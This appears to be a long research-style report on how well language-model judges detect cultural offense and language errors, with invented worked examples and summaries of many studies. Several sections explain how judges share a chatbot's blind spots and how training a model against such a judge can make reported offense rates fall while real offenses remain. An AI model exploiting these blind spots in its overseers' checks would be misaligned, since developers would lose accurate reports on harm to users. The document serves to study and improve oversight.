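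The rank correlation between the judges' scores and the native speakers' scores was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of language. With 100 texts, a correlation of 0.16 is not reliably different from zero. The table shows the average scores for correctness.

| Model that wrote the texts | Native speakers | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 3.82 | 2.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.24 | 2.58 |
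| Phi-3-mini | 3.04 | 2.36 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.39 | 2.56 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.70 | 2.16 |

The native speakers saw large differences between the models, while the judges gave nearly all of them about 2.5. The judges underrated the best texts and overrated most of the weak ones. They placed GPT-2 base, an English model from 2019 that the researchers had trained further on Bashkir, above YandexGPT. The native speakers agreed well on correctness (alpha 0.77), so disagreement among them can't explain this.

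If a judge of offense compressed its scores in the same way, it might not score any answer high enough for the developer to remove it. A lower threshold would help only if the judge ranked the answers correctly, and these judges did not do so when they scored correctness of language.

Comparing two texts at a time didn't solve the problem in Bashkir. Native speakers rated YandexGPT clearly above Mistral-7B on all three criteria. In the judges' comparisons, Mistral-7B won 18 of its 34, YandexGPT won 16 of its 36, and both tied the rest. Arabov and Khaybullina interpret this as a reversal of the native speakers' ranking, but the difference is so small that the judges may not have favored either model.

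The study measured only language quality, so it bears only indirectly on offense. A judge that can't tell good Bashkir from bad is unlikely to notice a disrespectful form of address or a pun. The judges were also small models trained mainly on Russian and English, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest current models would perform.

### Scores that are too low

Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, built chatbots that teach ten African languages to English speakers. To check their judge, GPT-5.2, they had native speakers rate 100 tutoring answers per language on the same four criteria. The native speakers gave higher scores than GPT-5.2 on most criteria. The gap was widest for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and smaller for coherence and naturalness. Yorùbá and Zulu showed more discrepancies than languages such as Amharic and Somali.

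Belay and colleagues conclude that the judge may underestimate the quality of the answers and miss cultural and linguistic nuance. That is plausible, but the native speakers may have been lenient, or the judge's lower scores may reflect real faults in the teaching that the speakers overlooked. The comparison is also between average scores, not verdicts on individual answers.

One of the four criteria, "linguistic and cultural accuracy", did mention offense. It was scored 1, 3, 5 or 7. The instructions assigned a 3 to answers with literal translations that are correct but socially awkward, and a 1 to answers that are culturally insensitive or contain invented grammar. Because a low score could reflect either cultural insensitivity or faulty grammar, the judge's lower scores on this criterion are not evidence that it detected more offense than the native speakers did, or that it raised more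 false alarms.

GPT-4 was too lenient in the comparison by Hada and colleagues, while GPT-5.2 was stricter than native speakers about the tutoring answers. The Bashkir judges were too harsh on good texts and too generous to most bad ones. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias in one language or task and subtract it in another. For example, raising every score by one point might correct a judge that is too strict about Yorùbá lessons, but it would make the judge's scores for Yorùbá insults worse if it is too lenient about those.

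## Why a judge misses the offenses that the tested model commits

A chatbot that has learned that the French associate chrysanthemums with funerals will usually recommend a different gift. The offenses it commits therefore tend to involve taboos it hasn't learned. A judge trained on similar text probably hasn't learned many of those taboos either. Because of this selection effect, the judge will miss a larger share of the chatbot's offenses than of a random sample of offenses.

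### How the selection effect works

In an invented example, a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 requests, each involving a different taboo. The chatbot and the judge both learned the same 800 taboos in training and didn't learn the other 200. The chatbot breaks 5% of the taboos it learned and 50% of the rest. The judge detects 90% of offenses against the taboos it learned and 10% of offenses against the rest.

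| | Taboos both models know | Taboos neither model knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Offenses the chatbot commits | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Offenses the judge catches | 36 | 10 | 46 |

The judge catches 46 of 140 offenses, a sensitivity of 33%. If researchers had instead tested it on 1,000 answers they had written to break each taboo once, it would have caught 740, or 74%. A judge can therefore catch a much larger share of the offenses people invent than of those a real chatbot commits.

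The gap widens as the chatbot becomes more careful. Suppose that after further training it breaks only 1% of the taboos it knows. Its offenses fall by 23%, from 140 to 108, but the number the judge catches falls by 63%, from 46 to about 17. The developer therefore sees a much larger improvement than really took place.

The example assumes that a model avoids the taboos it knows, which isn't always true. In the tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini fell into traps involving most of the taboos it recognized. If the chatbot in the example broke 40% of the taboos it knows and 50% of the others, the judge's sensitivity would be 71%, barely below the 74% for made-up offenses. So the effect should be stronger the more consistently a chatbot avoids the taboos it knows.

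It also assumes that the two models have the same gaps in their knowledge. If the judge still knew 80% of the taboos, but which ones it knew was independent of which ones the chatbot knew, its sensitivity would be 74% in both tests.

### How the worse case can look safer

Low sensitivity does the most harm when a developer compares cultures. In another invented example, the same judge grades 1,000 answers for each of two cultures. It catches 90% of offenses in culture A, which is well represented in the training data, and 30% in culture B, which is poorly represented. Its specificity is 95% in both.

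| | Culture A | Culture B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that really offend | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Offenses the judge catches | 90 | 60 |
| Offenses the judge misses | 10 | 140 |
| False alarms | 45 | 40 |
| Answers the judge flags | 135 (13.5%) | 100 (10%) |

The chatbot offends twice as often in culture B as in culture A, but the judge's reported rate is lower for B. A developer who could afford to improve the chatbot for only one culture would probably choose A. With these numbers, B would look worse only if the judge's sensitivity there exceeded 47.5%.

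If native speakers reviewed only the flagged answers, they would remove the false alarms, but culture A would still have the higher rate, at 9% compared with 6% for culture B. They would never see the 140 offenses that the judge missed. Someone also has to label a sample of the answers that the judge passed, and the methods for correcting such figures rely on this sample.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

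Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

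When two models came from the same company, this agreement was only about two to seven percentage points higher, after accounting for other similarities. The errors of more accurate models also overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't credit right answers to questions it had got wrong. So even a stronger judge is likely to be too generous to a weaker chatbot.

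In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested judges in a way closer to how developers use them. They asked nine judges, without an answer key, to decide whether 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct. They also measured how much more each model's mistakes resembled each judge's than chance would predict from the two models' accuracy.

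Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflected accuracy, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

One of their cases resembles the two-culture example. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B answered 51% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, ranked them in the opposite order on free-text answers, accepting 67% of Llama's and 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

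Goel and colleagues point out that their correlation does not show that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

Newer studies ask how much extra information a developer gets by adding more judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, 100 people had already given their answers, and the majority counted as correct. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

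effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above about 2.6. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.79 by the same measure.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagree at least moderately on two-thirds of the items, so the judges would probably make fewer errors on clearer material. But difficulty shared by all the judges explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

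In *Samiksha*, four judges similarly agreed with one another while all overrating GPT-5.

It is less clear whether choosing judges from different companies helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training runs. In one of its datasets, however, errors were clearly more similar within families than across them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. Their errors on the same items correlated at about 0.65 on the more robust measures, and the errors of models from the same family were not detectably more alike than those of other models.

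That study also lists explanations other than similar training text. The questions might mislead every model in the same way, or the answer key might be wrong. A wrong answer key is a concern for offense too, because labels from a few unrepresentative annotators would make several judges appear to share an error.

Models may also share biases in how they describe behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' ratings of models' answers with the models' questionnaire answers about themselves. The judges' ratings matched these self-descriptions in a way that human ratings of the same answers did not. If a developer asks a chatbot whether it respects local customs and then has a judge check, the two results might therefore agree because of a shared bias.

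### Self-preference and shared ignorance

Researchers first studied a narrower problem, that a judge may favor its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls this self-preference and distinguishes it from self-recognition, the ability to identify one's own text. A model can prefer its own answers without recognizing them.

Self-preference can be justified, because a good model's answers may be better than the alternatives. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, distinguished justified from mistaken self-preference using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check which answers were correct. Models that did better on the tasks were also better judges of them (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), and strong models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were correct.

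The exception was when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge favors itself. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge now had no answer of its own to prefer, but it often chose the wrong answer anyway. Across 16 models and nine datasets, these choices accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

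For example, when Llama 4 Scout judged its own wrong answers to reading questions, it gave them an average probability of 35.3% of being the better answer. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers left only 6.5 percentage points.

This is close to how the selection effect arises. A judge that would recommend chrysanthemums is likely to accept that recommendation from any chatbot. A judge from another company would remove the small part of the bias that depends on who wrote the answer, but the larger part would remain if the new judge hadn't learned the custom either.

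A preference for familiar wording might add to the problem. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that judges favor text they find easy to predict, including their own. In a poorly represented language, a judge might then prefer a stiff sentence that follows English patterns to one a native speaker would write. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting different models' answers in a single style reduced self-preference. But rewriting the answers doesn't give a judge cultural knowledge it lacks, such as which flower people place on graves.

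### What is known about culture

No study appears to have measured the selection effect for cultural offense. The closest is *JuICE* (2026), which tests how well judges find cultural and linguistic errors that chatbots made without being prompted to. Three models wrote 1,050 answers to everyday requests, such as writing a story or suggesting activities, for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two model judges marked errors in each answer, and the researchers kept an error only if every human reviewer agreed on it.

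The best judge found 48% of the errors that native speakers had identified. On the full set of errors, the six best judges found 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture and 25% to 55% of errors of connotation, as when a story presents the smell of jasmine as peaceful although Indonesians associate it with death and spirits. They did worst on omissions, finding only 19% to 31% of the cases where an answer left out something essential.

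These are the kind of errors that remain after a chatbot has used what it knows. The selection effect would produce low figures like these, but the figures don't prove it, because the researchers had no comparison set of errors chosen independently of the chatbots. Those errors might be just as hard to find. The task was also stricter than judging offense, since a judge had to mark roughly the right words. Many of the errors would annoy readers rather than insult them.

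A judge's scores can also be too generous when nearly every answer fails. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with a human annotator's on 1,238 answers. On two of the four criteria, the annotator gave almost no points, an average of 0.05, while the judge averaged 0.57 and 0.51. On another criterion the two agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. So close agreement on one criterion is weak evidence of agreement on the others. However, the study used only one annotator, so some of the gap may come from that person's strictness.

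Testing the selection effect directly would require two sets of offensive answers. Native speakers could label the offenses in a chatbot's ordinary answers, and other native speakers could write answers in the same style that break a random sample of local taboos. If the effect is real, a judge should catch a smaller share of the chatbot's offenses than of the human-written ones. The gap should be largest for judges that commit the same offenses when given the same requests.

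### How errors build up in circular evaluation

In circular evaluation, the same or similar models supply the test items, respond to them and judge the responses, with no independent human check. A norm that these models don't know can then be missed at several steps.

Suppose one model writes test items, another filters out poor ones, and a third judges the tested model's answers. For a well-known taboo that the tested model would break, each step might succeed 90% of the time, so the test would reveal the offense with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For a little-known taboo, the first model might write an item about it 10% of the time, the filter might keep the item 50% of the time, and the judge might flag the answer 30% of the time, which reduces the probability to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how weaknesses at each of the three steps can combine to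 make the test miss almost every offense of this kind.

A model asked to list a country's taboos can leave some out without any sign that they are missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found this problem when models tried to list every acceptable answer to a question. They were better at judging a single answer than at listing them all. So a model may recognize a taboo but still leave it out of a test or rubric it writes.

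In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) tested 13 models for problems such as political bias and stereotyping in scenarios from 12 countries, all in English. They used models for most of the process and added a human check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash played the user and scored the conversations from 1 to 10.

The judge was chosen by comparing candidates' labels for short example conversations with those of 60 people, five per country. Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority label 67.7% of the time. The human labels provide an independent check on the verdicts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also written the examples and the explanations attached to each possible label. People could reject Claude's interpretation of a conversation, but they couldn't add a local problem it had missed.

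Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.8 for political bias when the scenarios named no country and 1.2 when they were set in Egypt. The model may have been less biased in the Egyptian scenarios, the scenarios may have raised fewer of Egypt's real controversies, or the judge may have missed bias about those controversies. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

When a model filters out test items as "unclear" or "inoffensive", it can remove the very items whose offense it fails to detect. Models can also affect the reference labels. In *JuICE*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 helped to find the errors, which people then confirmed. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro located 55% of all the confirmed errors but only 46% of those that people had found themselves. This difference may arise partly because the native speakers found subtler errors, but it would also be expected if a judge did better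 on a test that a related model had helped to write.

Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed how often researchers check model judges in multilingual work. They found 650 papers that mentioned model judges in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language technology, as of November 2025. Of these, 33 used a judge to evaluate texts in multilingual or low-resource settings.

| Check on the judge | Papers |
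|---|---|
| Comparison with human or other trusted labels in at least one language | 23 |
| Consistency only | 2 |
| None | 8 |

Three of the unchecked studies judged text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o to score Nepali text. Another used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as the correct answers. The third used three models to score answers in Yorùbá.

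One of the 23 papers with a check built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from a single model family, and ten used only GPT models. Doğruöz and colleagues warn that relying on one family is especially risky for languages that few models handle, because the judge and the tested model may be the same or closely related.

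The survey covers one archive and many tasks, such as translation and summarization, so it doesn't show how common unchecked judges are in studies of offense. A paper that doesn't check its judge isn't necessarily circular, since people may have written the test items.

Developers also use judges to train chatbots, rewarding answers that the judge rates highly. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of judges that rate images, warns that a judge's cultural leaning can carry over into leaderboards and, through such training, into the next generation of models.

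Suppose that for culture B, training removes all 60 offenses that the judge catches and none of the 140 that it misses. The chatbot now offends in 14% of its answers. If the same judge grades it again and misses the same offenses, its only flags will be false alarms, on 5% of the 860 harmless answers. The reported rate will fall from 10% to 4.3%. Further training on those flags would teach the chatbot to avoid harmless answers.

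Averaging several judges' scores doesn't necessarily prevent missed offenses. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that an error shared by all the judges changes their average without causing disagreement. A developer who sends only disputed answers to native speakers would therefore never send an offensive answer that every judge missed.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues also found that a model gains less from training on another model's labels when the two make similar mistakes, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. In those experiments a weaker model labeled data for a stronger one, so the result may not apply directly to training on a strong judge's verdicts.

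### When recognizing an offense is easier than avoiding it

The main counterargument is that judging is easier than answering, because a judge only has to look for problems in a finished answer. Models in XL-SafetyBench recognized far more cultural sensitivities in short, direct questions than in longer requests, so a judge could catch many offenses that a chatbot with the same knowledge would commit.

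*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides evidence for this from factual knowledge. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and repeatedly tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could confirm it. The models consistently learned to confirm facts before they could state them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated material, the models also retained the ability to confirm facts better than the ability to state them.

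Leading models showed the same pattern on real events. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If a judge were similarly better at checking for taboos than a chatbot is at recalling them, it would catch many offenses despite sharing the chatbot's training data.

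But the advantage depends on how much the training data contain about a fact. With very little data, the models could neither state the fact nor confirm it. With somewhat more, they could confirm it but not state it, and with plenty they could do both. The models reached this last stage earlier for frequently documented events, such as stock prices, than for basketball scores, and they never fully reached it for lottery numbers.

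If taboos work the same way, a judge has the greatest advantage on those that appear occasionally in its training data. It has little or no advantage on taboos that are almost absent, as is common for poorly represented cultures. Even for stock prices, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both over 90% accurate, their failures coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

Taboos also differ from these facts in that a chatbot can avoid breaking many of them by luck. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer can be easier than checking one when many answers are acceptable. A chatbot asked for a gift idea can suggest chocolates without knowing which flowers are for funerals, but a judge checking another chatbot's list of flowers has to know which ones are acceptable.

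Changing norms also make offense harder to judge. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models stated the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A judge might similarly accept a word that has recently become an insult, because most of what it learned about the word dates from before the change.

Giving the judge an answer key helps, as it did in *NormAd*. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested two judges that received a documented norm along with the chatbot's answer. They matched human annotators on about 86% of 105 labels (kappa 0.72 to 0.73). When a judge labeled an answer as following the norm, the annotator agreed about 96% of the time. A judge given the norm need not share the chatbot's gap in knowledge, but it can still miss offenses against norms that nobody has written down for it.

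## Giving the judge local knowledge

A judge that never learned a taboo in training can still apply it if the prompt includes it. A general rubric doesn't include specific taboos. One criterion in *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025), for example, requires only respectful guidance suited to the user's cultural context.

### Answer keys written by native speakers

A native speaker can write the norm and its exceptions into an answer key. The table illustrates what an entry for the South Korean taboo on writing names in red might contain. Korean reviewers would have to confirm the details, especially the exceptions.

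| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | Many people in South Korea associate a living person's name written in red with death. |
| Where it applies | South Korea. Ask local reviewers before using it for Koreans abroad. |
| Flag the answer if | It suggests writing a living person's name in red, or helps with such a plan without a warning. |
| Do not flag if | Only the card or decorations are red; the name belongs to someone who has died; the red name is the imprint of a personal seal; the people named have said they don't mind; or the answer mentions the custom in order to explain it. |
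| Example to flag | "Write each guest's name in red to match the tree." |
| Example not to flag | "Use red cards and write the names in black." |
| Evidence | Two independent sources, names of the reviewers, date of the last check |

The exceptions are included because models given a rule tend to apply it too widely, as they did with the neutral stories in *NormAd*. The requirement for two sources comes from *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026), which collected symbols and customs with a hidden harmful meaning in one region, including ink colors for names. Two student researchers, at least one a native speaker, also had to approve each item.

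Judges do well when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. In *VideoNorms* (2025), GPT-5 compared models' descriptions of norms in videos with reference descriptions. Experts objected to 5 of 100 verdicts on American material and 6 of 100 on Chinese material. They reviewed the verdicts instead of scoring the answers independently, which may have made them more likely to agree. In *CURE* (2025), a judge and human annotators used the same rubric to decide whether answers about culture were correct. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.79, close to the 0.82 among the annotators. Of the 78 answers on which they disagreed strongly, 38% involved distinctions between subgroups, which an entry's exceptions could spell out.

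*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) tested more detailed rubrics. Native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect, with criteria for a good answer. Each criterion had to state the fact it tested, so that a judge wouldn't need to know it already. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000-dinar and 10,000-dinar banknotes, whose nicknames come from their red and green colors. A chatbot gave the names of other sums of money and attributed the nicknames to inflation after 2003. The rubric deducted points for errors, so the chatbot scored −26 out of a possible 37.

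Five judges then graded the answers with these rubrics. A perfect answer scores 100, and errors can push the score below zero. The judges' scores differed from a native expert's by an average of 10.2 points (GPT-5.4) to 13 points (Grok 4.3). Four of the five were too lenient, by 2 to 6.6 points on average. All five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones.

These judges received a list of the errors that an expert had already found in each answer. A judge that marked every listed error as present would have made no mistakes on that part of the rubric, so the lenient judges must have denied some of these errors or given credit that the expert withheld. Only one expert graded each answer, so some of the difference may come from the experts. This kind of rubric also can't save much human work, because a person has to read every answer first.

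A judge may also ignore the reference answer it is given. In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one judge to use a reference answer and another to work without one. The judge with the reference agreed more closely with the correct scores in each of six languages, by 0.06 to 0.09 on weighted kappa. But in some of its worst errors, it overlooked the reference and relied on its own knowledge, which was often wrong in the low-resource languages. The study used general questions about reasoning, writing and facts, not culture.

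### Where answer keys stop working

An answer key covers only the offenses its writers foresaw. Suppose it covers 60% of the offenses a chatbot commits, and the judge catches 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The judge's sensitivity is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%, but a developer who tested it only on items written from the key would measure 90%.

Keys also go out of date. Jang and colleagues fixed their collection before writing any test items, which keeps the results comparable but leaves out insults coined later. A nickname such as "Dori Dori" can become common during a single election campaign. Customs can also fade, and the judge will then raise false alarms until someone removes the entry.

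A written rule can make a custom look more uniform than it is. "Koreans consider red names unlucky" omits Koreans who find the idea old-fashioned, and a chatbot trained on the judge's verdicts would warn them too. Broad regional categories add to the problem. In CuRSE-Bench, "South Asia" includes Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and "Middle East" includes Pakistan. Jang and colleagues present these as working categories and record a narrower location for each item. They also removed items whose meaning is disputed, which prevents a judge from treating a contested reading as settled but leaves it without guidance on disputed norms. An entry could instead give the share of people who object, by age or religion, if a survey has measured it.

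### Retrieving local sources

Putting thousands of entries into every prompt would be impractical. A retrieval program instead searches a collection of local sources and adds the passages most closely related to the text being judged. A lexical search matches shared words, while a dense search compares numerical representations of meaning. Like an answer key, retrieval supplies facts that the judge lacks, but nobody has to match norms to test items by hand, and developers can update the collection without retraining the judge.

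The search may return a norm from the wrong place. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which helps a model write cultural norms, adds three retrieved statements to the prompt. It warns the model that they may describe another country, group or situation, and tells it to keep any limits on their scope.

Jang and colleagues found that information about the right region raised a judge's harm scores slightly, while information about the wrong region lowered them slightly more. They wrote English descriptions of images that look ordinary but have a harmful meaning in one region, and the judge scored the harm from 0 to 10. The East Asian items averaged 7.45 without any regional information, 7.67 with a paragraph about East Asian history, taboos and coded references, and 7.16 with a paragraph about Europe. The paragraphs described general kinds of taboo, so a passage stating the exact norm would probably help more.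 All the descriptions were meant to be harmful, so the experiment can't show whether the information also caused false alarms.

Retrieval depends on the text containing something to search for. If a chatbot addresses an elderly Korean customer too casually, the offense lies in the verb endings, and a search based on the conversation's topic is unlikely to find the relevant rule. For a poorly represented culture, there may be few written sources to search. Even when the search finds the right passage, a judge may fail to use it, since models often don't apply cultural facts they know, as *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) also found.

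### Asking the judge to play a local person

Some developers tell the judge to imagine being a member of the culture. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts its judge to assume the identity of a reader of the target language and check a translation for cultural conflicts.

The instruction "You are a Korean grandmother" contains no information about the taboo on red ink. It may change how strictly the model judges or which parts of its training it draws on, which could help if the model learned the taboo but wouldn't otherwise apply it. If the model never learned the taboo, the role can't supply it, and the model may fall back on outsiders' clichés about Koreans.

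The experiment with regional paragraphs supports this explanation. The judge that received the European paragraph was playing an expert on East Asia, but the role did not make up for the wrong information. Across all six regions, judges with a matching role and paragraph scored the hidden harms 7.74 on average, compared with 6.92 for a judge with neither. The two kinds of judge scored openly harmful descriptions almost identically. But the advantage on hidden harms disappeared in a 120-item pilot, in which the researchers told every judge to consider coded meanings and warned the role-playing judges against inflating their scores. Some of the benefit may therefore come from telling a judge what to look for.

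Comparisons with survey answers also give mixed results. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), adding a description of a person tended to make models match people's answers less well for the United Kingdom and South Africa, and made almost no difference for Brazil. Trying five prompt wordings did not produce a consistent improvement. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with respondents from both countries. On a questionnaire about moral values, a national role worked better when it matched the country where the model was made, but the World Values Survey showed the opposite. A developer therefore can't assume that a role that helped one judge will help another.

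Abdoli and colleagues told all five of their judges to act as experts in Arabic dialects, and four were still too lenient. They didn't test the judges without this role, so its effect is unknown.

### Training a judge

Fine-tuning trains a judge further on examples, in this case texts with the correct verdicts. It can teach the judge how strict to be and how to use a rubric, and it may improve the judge's reading of a language, but it can teach a norm only if the examples contain it. In *Samiksha*, a few rated examples helped one judge in a similar way, although they were in the prompt and left the model unchanged.

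Doddapaneni and colleagues trained a judge called Hercule for Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained judges for English, Spanish and Basque, including one based on Latxa, a model already adapted to Basque. Both teams used machine translations of the same 100,000 English examples. Their main test, RECON, contains answers that GPT-4o wrote to match a given score from 1 to 5, and that score counts as correct. Zubiaga and colleagues also used FLASK, a test with human scores.

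| Test | Measure | Trained judge (8 billion parameters) | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECON, six languages | Weighted kappa | Hercule: 0.73 | GPT-4o: 0.64 |
| RECON, Basque | Correlation | Latxa: 0.81 | GPT-5.2: 0.70 |
| FLASK, Basque | Correlation | Latxa: 0.31 | GPT-5.2: 0.61 |

The trained judges did better on RECON, which was built much like their training examples, but GPT-5.2 was far ahead at matching the scores people gave. Even on RECON in Basque, the two judges had almost the same average squared error (0.89 and 0.90). Latxa's scores rose and fell more closely with the correct ones, but they weren't noticeably nearer to them.

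Training also made a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of Latxa worse on FLASK, where its correlation with people's scores in Basque fell from 0.42 to 0.34. The model gave more top marks after each round of training and became less accurate at judging whether answers were harmless. A judge of offense with the same tendency would miss more insults.

Hercule also did fairly well in a check against native speakers, who scored new answers from three chatbots. Its scores correlated with theirs more strongly than GPT-4o's did in Bengali (0.42 against 0.37), Telugu (0.74 against 0.62) and Urdu (0.78 against 0.67), but less strongly in Hindi (0.53 against 0.61). With only 100 answers per language, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

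Neither study tested cultural offense. Their questions were general and translated from English, so the results don't show whether a trained judge recognizes more taboos. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer, since it trained two small models on people's safety ratings to find items that are sensitive for particular cultural groups. These items were harder to detect than ones that everyone considered unsafe. The study suggests using such models to choose which items people should label first, which is less demanding than giving the final verdict.

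### Judges built for a region

A small judge can lose most of its ability outside English, which is a good reason to want a regional one. *CultureGuard* (2025), a project to adapt safety training data to different cultures, tested models that developers use to block harmful text. One of them, Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2, caught 70% of harmful requests in English, 13% in Hindi and 11% in Japanese. The test covered general harm, not local taboos.

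Starting from a model that knows the language can help. In Basque, Latxa reached a correlation of 0.76 on RECON after training on English examples, while a general Llama model of the same size reached 0.72 after training on Basque translations. But Doddapaneni and colleagues found that Sarvam-2B, a model built for Indian languages, did worse than the general model Gemma-2B after the same training, with an average kappa of 0.57 compared with 0.62 in Bengali, Hindi and Telugu. They suspect that Sarvam's original training data were too narrow.

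A regional model may also read the language well without knowing the norms. Abdoli and colleagues summarize *Fluent but Foreign*, a study by Agarwal and colleagues that tested Indian and global models against national surveys and questions collected from local communities. The Indian models matched local norms no better than the global ones, and further regional training could even damage a model's existing cultural knowledge. The weak results of country-specific models in XL-SafetyBench are consistent with these findings.

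### Panels of several judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. This corrects errors that only one or a few of them make. Suppose each of three judges misses 20 of 100 offenses. If their misses are independent, at least two of them miss the same offense with a probability of

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

The panel then misses about 10 offenses instead of 20. Now suppose 12 of the 100 offenses break norms that none of the judges knows, so all three miss them. Each judge's other 8 misses fall independently among the remaining 88 offenses. The panel misses the 12 and about 2 others, for a total of about 14. Adding more judges with the same gap could not reduce the total below 12.

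In this second case, the correlation between two judges' errors is about 0.55. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured almost the same correlation, 0.56, for three judges from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. By the formula for the effective number of judges, these three are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. When choosing the better of two answers, they were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93% of the time. On a set of safety comparisons, the average judge was right 71% of the time and the majority vote 68%.

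One good judge may do better than a panel. In Kohli's tests of logical inference, the best of nine judges was about as accurate as the majority vote on one dataset (71.8% against 72%) and more accurate on the other two (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Giving more weight to better judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors. But a developer can identify the best judge for a culture only by comparing the candidates' judgments with those of native speakers.

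If each judge misses most offenses, a majority vote will miss more than a single judge does, even when the judges' errors are independent. Three judges that each miss 60 of 100 offenses would miss about 65 by majority vote. Flagging an answer whenever any judge objects would reduce the misses to about 22. But if each judge also wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, this rule would wrongly flag about 14% of them.

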